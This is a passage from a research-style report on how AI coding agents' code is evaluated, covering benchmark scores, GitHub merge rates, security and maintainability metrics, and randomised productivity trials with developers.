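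The maintainer's objection is reasonable, and the task required using the function for every warning. But in a normal review, the maintainer would leave a comment and the agent could fix the problem in a minute. FrontierCode, like METR's study, allows no second attempt, so code that scores zero can be anything from useless to almost ready.

### FrontierCode scores from June to October 2026

In June, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The revised version, 1.1, gives zero to any run that consulted a source containing the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on this version and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3%.

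Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) describes a harder benchmark than version 1.1, with 43% more blocking criteria and reference solutions that change 67% more files. The tasks come from a wider range of projects. The benchmark also puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that an agent should infer from the request and the existing code. For example, if a request reports a bug in one part of the code and a parallel part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

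| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The weaker models' scores fell far more than the stronger ones', so models that were close on version 1.1 differed widely in how well they handled bigger and less fully specified tasks. The change combined larger tasks with stricter criteria, and the scores don't show how much each contributed to the drop.

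A score of 45.5% is an average across patches, not the share that maintainers would merge. Suppose an agent attempts a task five times. Three patches meet every blocking criterion and earn 90%, 80% and 70%, while the other two each fail at least one and earn nothing. The average score is 48%, but 60% of the patches are mergeable by the benchmark's own standard. Cognition calls the share of mergeable patches the pass rate, and it can never be lower than the score.

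Cognition has a commercial interest in how coding models compare. It also keeps FrontierCode's tasks private to avoid contamination, so outsiders can't audit the graders as OpenAI did with SWE-Bench Pro. Epoch AI lists FrontierCode results but takes them from Cognition's leaderboard, so they are not an independent check.

### Merge rates on GitHub

Maintainers make real merge decisions outside the artificial conditions of these studies. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) contains 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents had opened on GitHub by August 2025. Most studies of this dataset use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity.

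The first analysis, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), reports that projects accepted 64% of pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, 49% from Devin and 35% from GitHub Copilot, all well below the rate for humans. Later analyses of the same dataset give quite different figures. The first column below combines rates from *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses the whole subset. The second comes from *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), which uses 7,156 of the pull requests.

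| Agent | Whole subset | Filtered sample |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 83% | 78% |
| Cursor | 65% | 75% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 72% |
| Devin | 54% | 62% |
| Copilot | 43% | 68% |

Copilot comes last in one column and ahead of Devin in the other. Some of its unmerged pull requests were never finished. Of the 528 that Yu and colleagues looked at that named no co-author, over half had titles marking them as work in progress. They also counted open pull requests as unmerged. Another analysis, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), finds that the odds of a merge were 3.6 times as high for Claude Code as for Copilot and 7.1 times as high as for Devin, with no significant difference between Claude Code and Codex. These rankings depend too much on the method to guide a choice between agents.

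An agent's merge rate also depends on the kind of work it does. Agents do better on documentation than on new features and bug fixes, so an agent used mostly for documentation will have a higher merge rate than an equally good one given harder jobs.

Combining data from different agents can reverse a result. Across all five agents, projects merged 53.8% of pull requests that listed a co-author, usually a human, and 79.8% of those that didn't. This difference doesn't show that human involvement hurts, because Codex accounts for 65% of the data, has a high merge rate and rarely lists a co-author, while Copilot and Devin usually list one and have low merge rates. Among Copilot's pull requests alone, projects merged 47.4% of those with a co-author and 6.2% of those without.

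This second comparison is misleading too, because Copilot's pull requests without a co-author are mostly early drafts with a single commit (a saved set of edits). When Yu and colleagues compared only pull requests with several commits, within the same project, the difference shrank to 4.8 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Only 38 of these pull requests lacked a co-author, so the researchers could have missed a moderate effect.

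Merge rates for agent and human pull requests are hard to compare because maintainers treat familiar contributors differently. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), maintainers merged 89.7% of pull requests written without AI by the most established contributors, but 78.4% of those by people who had not previously owned code in the project. The difference in merge rates between agents and humans therefore depends partly on who uses the agents.

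A rejection doesn't always mean the code was bad. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a manually classified sample in which most rejected agent pull requests had been abandoned by reviewers, duplicated other work, or failed the project's builds or tests.

### Merges without review

Many merges involve no review. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that 57.7% of the merged agent pull requests in the AIDev subset were merged within six minutes. Merged agent pull requests that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and humans, 9.6% of those from agents and 2.9% of those from humans were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment.

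Projects also differ a great deal in how they handle agent pull requests. About two-fifths of the variation in waiting time is between projects, even after Russo accounts for the agent, the size of the change and several other factors. Most of the projects received pull requests from only one agent, so it is hard to separate an agent's quality from the habits of the projects that use it.

Outside popular projects, developers may usually merge their own pull requests. Hua (2026) checked 2,019 pull requests by 194 users of Claude Code in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*. The person who opened the pull request also merged it in 95% of cases, and 90% of the pull requests had no approval from any other account.

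Hua tested whether a better model raises the merge rate. In June 2026, a US export control directive made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua compared 297 of these users with 8,908 developers who had never used Fable 5, and estimated that access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3).

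This is good evidence that the model made little difference to the merge rate, but only weak evidence that it had little effect on the work itself. Before Fable 5's release, its users were already merging 92.7% of their pull requests within a week, so the rate had little room to rise. They could also have spent longer correcting the weaker model's code before merging it, or given that model easier tasks.

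If the author of a pull request is also the one who approves it, a merge mostly shows that the author was satisfied. Several studies have therefore followed agents' code after the merge:

- *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines 30 merged fixes that were supposed to make software faster. Nine brought no significant gain or made it slower. Of the 28 fixes whose tests could be checked, 17 had tests that also passed on the unfixed code, which is the weakness FrontierCode looks for.
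- *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracks 6,774 merged agent pull requests. The odds that one later needed a fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects.
- Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, studied 182 projects. For each increase of ten percentage points in the share of changes a project merged without review, its agent-written code needed about 6% more maintenance.

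The last result is only a correlation, and projects that skip reviews may be careless in other ways. Still, it gives some reason to treat a merge after a real review as better evidence of quality than a merge by the code's own author.

### Subjective and changing standards

Review is partly a matter of taste. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the fixes that their own projects had merged, yet on average they rated those fixes 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the disagreements must have been about details. It isn't known how often two maintainers would agree about the same patch, because the two from scikit-learn reviewed different ones. Similarly, for 80% of the tasks in Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, partly because closer inspection revealed problems in the original.

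Inconsistent reviewing makes a single verdict unreliable, but it can't easily explain METR's main result, because reviewers with the same habits accepted 68% of the human fixes and only about 40% of the AI patches that had passed the same tests. METR also tried a more lenient standard, accepting any patch that the maintainer rated at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human fixes met this standard, and the gap between the test results and the maintainers' judgments remained about as large. METR couldn't rule out a more worrying explanation, that reviewers recognised AI-written code by its style and judged it more harshly.

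METR notes that maintainers' standards may also change as agents write and review more of the code. Conventions that exist mainly to help human readers could matter less if agents do most of the maintenance. In its pilot report, METR considers this possible but somewhat unlikely, because clear structure and good documentation become more useful as a project grows, whoever maintains it.

Agents can also learn a project's standards if somebody writes them down. Of the projects Russo examined, 53.5% already had a file of instructions for coding agents. METR's agents often guessed at conventions that such a file could spell out, so some of the rejections for poor quality may be easy to prevent. Faults such as the one in the LOG_WARNING patch are harder to prevent this way, because the maintainer would have to foresee them.

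Maintainers of large open-source projects also have stricter requirements than many people who ask for code. Code that pytest's maintainer would send back for its style could still be useful in a script that one person will run once or twice. In a library that thousands of other projects depend on, meeting the maintainer's extra requirements is part of what makes code useful.

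## Measurements of security, speed and maintainability

Maintainers often reject working code because of its quality, but they can review only a few hundred patches for a study. Automatic tools can check thousands of programs for security holes, slow code or tangled structure. These tools measure security, speed and maintainability indirectly, and some measures are much better than others.

### Static analysis

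A static analyser searches source code for patterns that often cause trouble, without running the code. One rule might flag any line that inserts a user's text directly into a database query. Static analysis is quick and needs no tests, but it misses insecure code that matches none of its rules and flags some harmless code.

Two popular analysers, Bandit and CodeQL, can give very different results. Kadam cites a study in which Bandit flagged 28% to 46% of a set of generated programs as insecure, while CodeQL flagged 9.1% to 17% of the same programs, about a third as many.

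The lower figure isn't necessarily the better one. In another study that Kadam cites, CodeQL found only 27 of 120 manually confirmed Java vulnerabilities. In code from GitHub Copilot, CodeQL found the weakness researchers were looking for in 18% of samples, while manual inspection found it in 74%. A clean report from one analyser is therefore weak evidence that a program is secure.

### Exploit tests and joint scores

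The alternative is to run the program and attack it. A successful attack proves that the program is vulnerable. But a program that does nothing is hard to attack, so a security score means little unless the program also works.

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests generated code for both correctness and security. It asks models to write back ends, the parts of web applications that run on a server and handle users' requests. Combining 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks gives 392 tasks. Each application has functional tests and attacks written by security experts. Some attacks send malicious requests, while others search the application's database for secrets such as unprotected passwords.

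One of the applications is a calculator that receives an expression such as "2+2" as text. The easiest solution is to run the text as code, which gives the right answer but also lets an attacker run any code on the server. A secure version has to check the text first, and the secure solutions to this task were about 15% longer than the insecure ones.

BaxBench's main score, sec_pass@k, is calculated like pass@k, but a program counts only if it passes every functional test and resists every attack. In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the best score on functional tests alone, 60%, and o3-mini had the best joint score, 35%. Attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs. In Kadam's October 2026 experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 had a joint score of 58.5%. Some programs that count as secure may still be vulnerable to attacks that the benchmark doesn't include.

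*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to single functions. Its requests involve something that affects security but never mention security. Each task has two reference solutions, one that works but is insecure and one that works and is secure. The functional tests have to accept both, and the security test has to reject the insecure one.

One of the security weaknesses CWEval tests for is log injection. Suppose the booking system records each user's name in a log. A user could enter a name that contains a line break followed by a fake entry, such as a cancellation by an administrator. The program should remove the line break before logging the name. Nobody asked for this, so leaving it out is a failure of completeness only if a competent developer would have inferred that it was needed. Most developers would probably agree that a calculator shouldn't run arbitrary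 code, but fewer might think of line breaks in a log.

Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, ran 32 models on CWEval's 119 tasks, with 100 attempts per task. They calculated

gap = func@k − func-sec@k

where func@k is the chance that at least one of k programs works, and func-sec@k is the chance that at least one both works and passes the security test. With one attempt, the gap is the share of all programs that work but are insecure. Among the newest flagship models from seven developers, it ranged from 0.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's code worked 94% of the time, so about 30% of its working programs were insecure.

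The gap on its own can hide how much safer a newer model's code is. From Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of programs that were both working and secure rose from about 38% to 66%. The gap barely narrowed because the share of working programs rose almost as much.

Progress also varied by type of weakness. Nearly every working program was still open to log injection, whichever model wrote it. In one text-search task, the newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek did worse than their predecessors. The older models treated the user's input as plain text, but the newer ones treated it as a regular expression (a search pattern), so an attacker could enter a pattern that takes extremely long to process.

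The choice of library can also affect security. When a program had to verify a digital signature, 73% of the working Go programs were insecure, compared with only 4% of the Python ones. The Python library requires the programmer to specify which signing algorithm to accept, so almost every Python program did.

### Kabanov's test of four models

In July 2026, Ilya Kabanov of the research organisation The Weather Report published a test of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two Gemini models (3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash) on 200 coding tasks. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the models' solutions were functionally correct 83% to 95% of the time, but only 24% to 36% were both correct and free of the flaw the task was designed to expose.

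Checkmarx, which sells software security tools, initiated and funded the research. It says it didn't design the tests or influence the conclusions, but it benefits if companies worry about AI-written code. Checkmarx also describes the result differently in its summary, where 24% to 36% is the share of *working* code that was secure, which would be about 20% to 34% of all solutions. On either reading, at least 47% of each model's solutions worked but contained the flaw.

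Tests with the SusVibes benchmark have also found that AI-generated code often works but is insecure. Zhao, Wang and colleagues built the benchmark from feature requests in real open-source projects (*Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, 2025). In the 2026 conference version, Zhao and colleagues report that 79.3% of the solutions that passed the functional tests were insecure. Kadam tested newer models and found that the leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks.

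These rates don't apply to programming in general, because every SusVibes task is based on a vulnerability that a real project once had. They also don't show that models write less secure code than people, because human developers introduced the original vulnerabilities.

Kabanov also tried to make the models' code safer. Telling them to follow good security practice raised the share of correct and secure solutions by only 1 to 8 percentage points. Requiring them to first analyze how someone might attack the program, known as a threat model, raised the share to between 43% and 49%. Adding a security review afterwards raised it to between 47% and 56%, but used four to five times the original amount of computation.

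In several cases, the model's code lacked the right defence even though its plan included it. A developer who read only the plan might think the code was secure, and developers who use AI assistants can already be overconfident about security.

### Run time compared with a reference solution

EffiBench measures speed by running a generated program and a fast human-written solution to the same problem, then dividing the generated program's run time by the human solution's. A ratio of 1 means the two are equally fast. According to Kadam, GPT-4's programs took 3.12 times as long as the human solutions on average. The human solutions are meant to be fast, so GPT-4's programs weren't necessarily slower than an ordinary developer's code.

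Speed tests need inputs large enough to reveal a difference. A function that compares every booking with every other one makes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 bookings, while one that sorts them first makes about 10,000. With only the two bookings in the original test, the difference would be too small to notice.

Run time is also a noisy measure. In one set of measurements, the same program's run time varied by 12% between runs, while the number of instructions the processor carried out varied by 0.03%. Another team reran 1,538 tasks from four efficiency benchmarks 30 times. On the tests provided, only 6.11% of the solutions presented as fast were significantly faster than the ordinary reference solutions. Small differences between models on such benchmarks may therefore not reflect real differences in the speed of their code.

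Better models don't seem to write faster code. Kadam used EffiBench-X, a successor to EffiBench that covers six languages and scores speed relative to an expert's solution (higher is better). Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48% and the much weaker gpt-oss-120b scored 61%. On EvalPerf, which counts instructions, they scored 78 and 79. These scores include programs that gave wrong answers, which could favour a weaker model if its wrong programs finish quickly because they skip necessary work.

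### Cyclomatic complexity and the Maintainability Index

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a piece of code. For an ordinary function, it equals the number of decision points plus one. The original bookings function has a loop and an "if", so its complexity is 3, or 4 with tools that also count the "and". Adding the missing sort wouldn't change the complexity, but adding the check for backwards bookings would raise it by one.

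The Maintainability Index combines complexity with two measures of size. A common version is

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln(V) − 0.23C − 16.2 ln(L)

where C is cyclomatic complexity, L is the number of lines, and V is the Halstead volume, which depends on how many operators and operands (such as variables and constants) the code contains and how many of them are different. A higher score is supposed to mean that the code is easier to maintain. Radon, a popular tool for Python, rescales the result to between 0 and 100 and adds a bonus for comments.

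That bonus can be large. In Huang and colleagues' data, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote programs of nearly the same length and complexity for the easy tasks, yet o3's averaged 87 on the index and DeepSeek-R1's averaged 65. The most obvious difference is that o3's programs averaged 3.6 lines of comments and DeepSeek-R1's had almost none. Good comments help readers, but Radon adds the same bonus for useless ones.

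Researchers have long criticised these measures as poor predictors of what people find readable or easy to change. Kadam describes a comparison of 787,562 pairs of human-written and AI-written functions in which complexity measures added little information beyond function size. In another experiment, some systems produced code that had a high Maintainability Index but became less correct when the requirements changed, which is when maintainable code should do well.

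Other automatic ratings have similar problems. In Szych and Schwerk's survey, described earlier, a quality checker gave its top grade to a program that none of the ten developers wanted to work on. Language models don't rate readability reliably either. In one test, the correlation between their scores and human ratings was 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

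Simply counting the issues an analyser reports may work better. Kadam rated 440 programs by hand, and those with more maintainability issues usually got lower ratings (a correlation of −0.81). But a low count is weaker evidence of quality if someone has already used the same analyser to improve the code. When models revised code in response to an analyser's reports, maintainability issues per thousand lines fell by over 60%, yet an AI judge rated the revised code lower than code chosen from four ordinary attempts.

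### How agents' code changes over successive requests

Most benchmarks end after one request, but poor structure mainly causes trouble later, when somebody has to change the code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents extend their own programs over a series of requests. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 steps called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool for searching Python code, then adds support for two more languages, then for more complicated search patterns, and so on. At each checkpoint, the agent receives the new requirements and its existing code, but not the earlier conversation or the tests.

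The researchers track two properties of the code. Verbosity is the share of lines that are either duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. To calculate it, they first give each function a "mass":

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the total mass of functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the total mass of all functions. Suppose a program has two 16-line functions, each with a complexity of 3, and one 36-line function with a complexity of 12. Their masses are 12, 12 and 72, so erosion is 72/96, or 0.75. If the third function's complexity were 10, erosion would be zero. A minor edit to a small program can therefore change the score greatly.

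The table shows some of the results. A checkpoint counts as fully passed only if the code passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. The core tests cover only what the requirements explicitly mention or show.

| Code | Checkpoints fully passed | Core tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5, told to avoid wasteful code | 9.2% | 63.3% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
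| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 51.0% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| 473 human repositories | – | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

None of the 15 models solved any problem from start to finish. Erosion rose during 77% of the attempts and verbosity during 75.5%. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to the program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240.

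Human code deteriorates too, but less often. Erosion rose in 53% of the human repositories. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the agents. Orlanski and colleagues wrote many of the verbosity rules to catch habits they had seen in agents' code, and the human projects are a different kind of software from the benchmark's small tools.

Instructions greatly improved the initial quality of the code. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 a list of wasteful patterns to avoid, its average erosion fell by more than half, to below the human average, and its verbosity came close to the human average. The code still tended to get worse with each request, and GPT-5.5 fully passed fewer checkpoints than without the list. Erosion may make later changes harder, but reducing it did not improve correctness over the three to eight checkpoints of a problem. A longer series of requests might give a different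 result.

### Whether newer models write better patches

*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, July 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek V3.2, on SWE-bench Lite. The newer models solved more tasks. To compare quality fairly, the study used only tasks that both models in a pair had solved, 71 for Claude and 56 for DeepSeek.

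The study used CodeQL and CodeScene, a tool that rates maintainability, to check how each patch changed the project's code. It also measured processor time and peak memory while the project's tests ran. Neither analyser showed a significant difference between patches from older and newer models. Differences in processor time were small and inconsistent, and the newer models' patches used slightly more memory.

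The study could easily have missed an improvement. Most patches changed nothing that CodeQL could detect, and tasks that both models can solve are likely to be easy, with little room for bad design. In METR's study, maintainers saw better code quality in a newer Claude model, Sonnet 4.5. Kadam also found that stronger models scored better on maintainability and security. Sun and colleagues' result is better evidence that these tools reveal little about small patches than it is that newer models write no better code.

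### AI-written code in real repositories

Real projects rarely record which code came from a model. For *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (March 2026), Mao, Zhao and colleagues looked for comments in which programmers said so, such as "generated by ChatGPT". They searched GitHub for the names of 11 AI tools, then removed irrelevant matches using rules, a language model and some manual labelling, which left 19,816 files. They then determined whether each comment referred to the whole file or only to part of it, such as the function below the comment. In manual checks, 98 of 100 files and 87 of 100 functions were correctly identified as AI-written.

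The researchers compared this code with human code of similar length from the same project and in the same language. They took the human code from before the project's first known use of AI, to reduce the risk that it was AI-written too.

The two kinds of code had very similar structure and complexity. On several other measures, the human code did no better or did worse:

| Measure | AI-written code | Human code |
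|---|---|---|
| CodeQL alerts per 1,000 lines | 10.04 | 13.56 |
| High-risk alerts per 1,000 lines | 0.514 | 0.52 |
| Duplicated lines | 14.3% | 27.6% |

The human code also contained more hard-coded passwords and other secrets. The AI-written code had fewer alerts overall, but about half of all alerts concerned unused or ineffective code, and the rate of high-risk alerts was almost the same for both. The results varied by language. In C, for example, the AI-written code had more alerts.

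These findings seem to conflict with SlopCodeBench, where agents wrote far more verbose code than people. But SlopCodeBench's agents worked alone, while developers in the real projects chose which suggestions to keep, probably edited many of them, and mostly used AI for small changes. Most of the labelled code also came from general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, so the findings may not apply to code from current agents.

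Programmers who label their AI-written code may also be more careful than those who don't. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) instead identifies AI-written changes in more than 6,000 repositories from the records that coding assistants leave in a project's history. This catches changes without a comment, but it misses code that a developer pasted in from a chatbot.

Mao and colleagues found one possible disadvantage of AI-written code. It needed about as many later changes as human code in the first week but more over 30 and 90 days, which could mean that it was harder to maintain. However, the researchers chose human code from periods when the project's size was stable, and code written at such times may need fewer changes whoever wrote it.

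## Studies of whether generated code helps developers

Code can do well on all of these measures and still be little help to the person who asked for it. Its usefulness depends partly on how much work that person has left to do, so researchers also have to study people. Some ask developers to rate generated code. Others measure how quickly developers work, or how much they finish, with and without AI, and these results often differ from the ratings.

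### Ratings of single suggestions

In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value of AI-Pair Programmers*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022) asked whether programmers value code that fails its tests. They had five models from the CodeGen and Codex families attempt 60 HumanEval problems, then had 49 professional programmers at a large technology company judge 12 solutions each.

For each problem, the programmer saw the description, the tests, the generated code and the reference solution, and answered three questions on five-point scales:

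1. Do the two programs behave identically? (At this stage the programmer didn't know which one a model had written.)
2. How useful would the generated code be as a starting point?
3. How much effort would it take to turn it into a correct solution?

The researchers treated the answers as ratings of accuracy, value and effort. They dropped three participants who had rushed and done worse than chance, which left ratings of 290 generated programs.

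| Measure | Correlation with rated value |
|---|---|
| Rated effort (a high score means little effort) | 0.94 |
| Rated accuracy | 0.87 |
| Passing the tests | 0.61 |
| Edit similarity to the reference solution | 0.48 |
| BLEU | 0.36 |

Programmers gave a rating of at least "somewhat useful" to 75 of the 77 programs that passed their tests and to 90 of the 213 that failed (42%). Dibia and colleagues give an example of useful but incorrect code, a function that should check whether two words are anagrams. It checks that the words have the same length and that every letter of the first appears in the second. This wrongly accepts "aab" and "abb", but a programmer could fix it in a minute.

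The 42% is probably too high for failing code in general. Dibia and colleagues wanted to study cases where test results and text similarity disagreed, so they made these about two-thirds of their problems. Such cases were about 30% of the strongest model's results on HumanEval as a whole. Their sample therefore contained unusually many failing programs that closely resembled a correct one.

The programmers also had the correct solution in front of them. Someone who gets the anagram function from an assistant first has to notice that it's wrong, which may take longer than fixing it. The effort ratings leave out most of the work of noticing the error.

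To give partial credit for code that is nearly right, Dibia and colleagues propose a combined measure:

edit similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed ÷ length of the longer program)

combined score = min(1, pass + edit similarity)

Here "pass" is 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Suppose the tests for the bookings function included out-of-order bookings, and the reference solution differed from the agent's only by sorting them. Adding the sort takes eight characters and makes the function 306 characters long. The agent's version would fail the tests but get a combined score of 0.97.

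The combined score correlated with rated value at 0.70, compared with 0.61 for the tests alone. But the researchers tried the formula only on the ratings that had led them to it, so the improvement may be smaller on new data. Edit similarity was meant to estimate effort, but it correlated less strongly with the effort ratings than the tests did (0.51 against 0.62). A score of 0.97 also greatly overstates the code's value if the developer never notices that the sort is missing.

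These were short functions written by models from 2022 or earlier. A current agent may change dozens of files at once, and it is harder to judge how much repair such a change needs than it is for ten lines of code.

### The Human-Centric Composite Score

Researchers have since tried to measure more of what developers want from generated code. *Beyond Pass@k*, a 2026 paper, introduces the Human-Centric Composite Score, which combines readability, adherence to a developer's style and ease of review. Its benchmark has 1,800 coding tasks with developers' style profiles and reviews by 120 developers.

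Across six model families, the composite score had a correlation of 0.92 with pass@1, the share of tasks solved with one attempt. This is evidence that test scores track some of what developers want from a model. But with only six data points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.43 to 0.99. The rankings also differed, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best composite score of the models without extra training but not the best pass@1.

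We could infer little about single solutions from even a perfect correlation across models, because it compares averages. Suppose six models solve 40%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of their tasks, and their average readability scores are 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 points. The correlation across models is exactly 1. Suppose also that the readability of each model's programs has a standard deviation of 20 points and is unrelated to whether they pass. The correlation between passing and readability is then only about 0.23 if we pool all the programs, and zero for a developer who uses just one of the models.

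It could even be negative, because the extra steps that make a program correct can also make it slightly harder to read. Dibia and colleagues measured something different, but their correlation of 0.61 is for individual programs, so it is the better guide to what passing a test indicates about the code a developer sees.

*Beyond Pass@k* also reports objective measures of code review. When reviewers read code optimised for the composite score, they took 28% less time on average, and the share of defects they found rose by 15 percentage points. Training a model to write such code lowered its pass@1 by only one percentage point.

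### Whether better benchmark scores save time

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured how long people took to finish programming tasks with models of different strength. The 243 participants, 80% of them students, had 35 minutes to solve as many short tasks as they could in an online editor. Some worked without AI, and the others had either autocomplete, which suggests code as they type, or a chat window. The model had no access to the task unless the participant typed it in, much as an assistant in ordinary use has no access to what a programmer has in mind.

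Participants without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task.

| Model | Difference in average time per task |
|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds longer |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds shorter |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds shorter |
| GPT-4o | 60 seconds shorter |

Only the saving with GPT-3.5 was statistically significant, and no model significantly raised the number of tasks that people finished.

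The weakest model was the least helpful, so benchmark scores gave some indication of helpfulness. But the time people saved did not rise in proportion to the scores. Among the chat models, CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than CodeLlama-7b on HumanEval, and people who used it were about 23% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only about 8% faster, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o did not improve significantly on this, although Mozannar and colleagues added that group later and did not assign people to it at random.

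The kind of task seemed to matter too. People with AI spent 26% less time on data manipulation and 17% less on editing existing code. They spent 11% more on the algorithmic problems, which came from HumanEval. These differences are only suggestive, but oddly, the models helped least with the problems researchers most often used to rank them.

Participants' preferences were a poor guide to time saved. They worked faster with CodeLlama-34b than with CodeLlama-7b, but rated it as less helpful and accepted a smaller share of its autocomplete suggestions (5% versus 9%). Some complained that its suggestions ignored the surrounding code, and its chat replies took about twice as long to arrive. Participants also rated chat as much more helpful than autocomplete, but performed similarly with both.

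All four models are now obsolete. Hua, whose study of the Fable 5 suspension appears earlier, also examined 1,208 developers who upgraded to newer Claude models in 2026. The developers switched at one of five upgrades, each of which raised the SWE-Bench Pro score by 5 to 18 points. In the week after switching, the share of their pull requests merged within seven days changed by −0.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.9 to +0.2). That share was already about 95%, so it had little room to rise.

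The number of merged pull requests had more room to grow. In a similar comparison over six upgrades, developers who switched merged 2.4% more per week than those who didn't (−4.9% to +10.2%). So there may have been no gain, or a gain of 10%, which would matter to an employer. Hua suggests that developers mostly give agents work that the older model could already do. If so, a better model would help more only once developers learned to give it harder tasks, and one week is a short time for that. Counting pull requests would also miss the benefit to a developer who merged as many as before but finished earlier each day.

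### METR's randomised trials

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The developers completed 246 tasks on their own projects, which they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

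Before starting, the developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

This is weak evidence about current agents, because the models are several generations old and people who know a mature project well need the least help with it. The error in the developers' estimates still matters, because it casts doubt on any survey that asks people how much time AI saves them.

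METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

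METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because developers avoided working without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without.

The effect on the results could be large. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. With AI, five would take 9 hours each and the other five would take 2 hours each. Over all ten tasks, AI would save 45% of the time. If the developer keeps the five 2-hour tasks out of the study, the researchers will find a saving of only 10%.

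Other problems affected the tasks that did enter the trial:

- Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people tended to abandon the longest ones, the average time without AI came out too low.
- Developers who ran an agent often worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.
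- METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.
- Some developers produced different amounts of documentation or tests with AI than without it, so the two sets of times are not for quite the same work.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time saved, and that AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. This is plausible, but the trial is weak evidence for it, because even the returning developers' result is consistent with no time saved.

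Developers may also have good reasons other than speed to prefer AI. One participant compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. A tool that makes work less tiring can be worth using even if the work takes slightly longer. A high rating is evidence that somebody wants the tool, but measuring how much time it saves requires a comparison with working without it.

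### Faster work and more valuable work

Saving time on a task is of little use if the task wasn't worth doing. METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, founders and other technical workers between February and April, asking separately how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI and how much AI had increased the value of what they produced.

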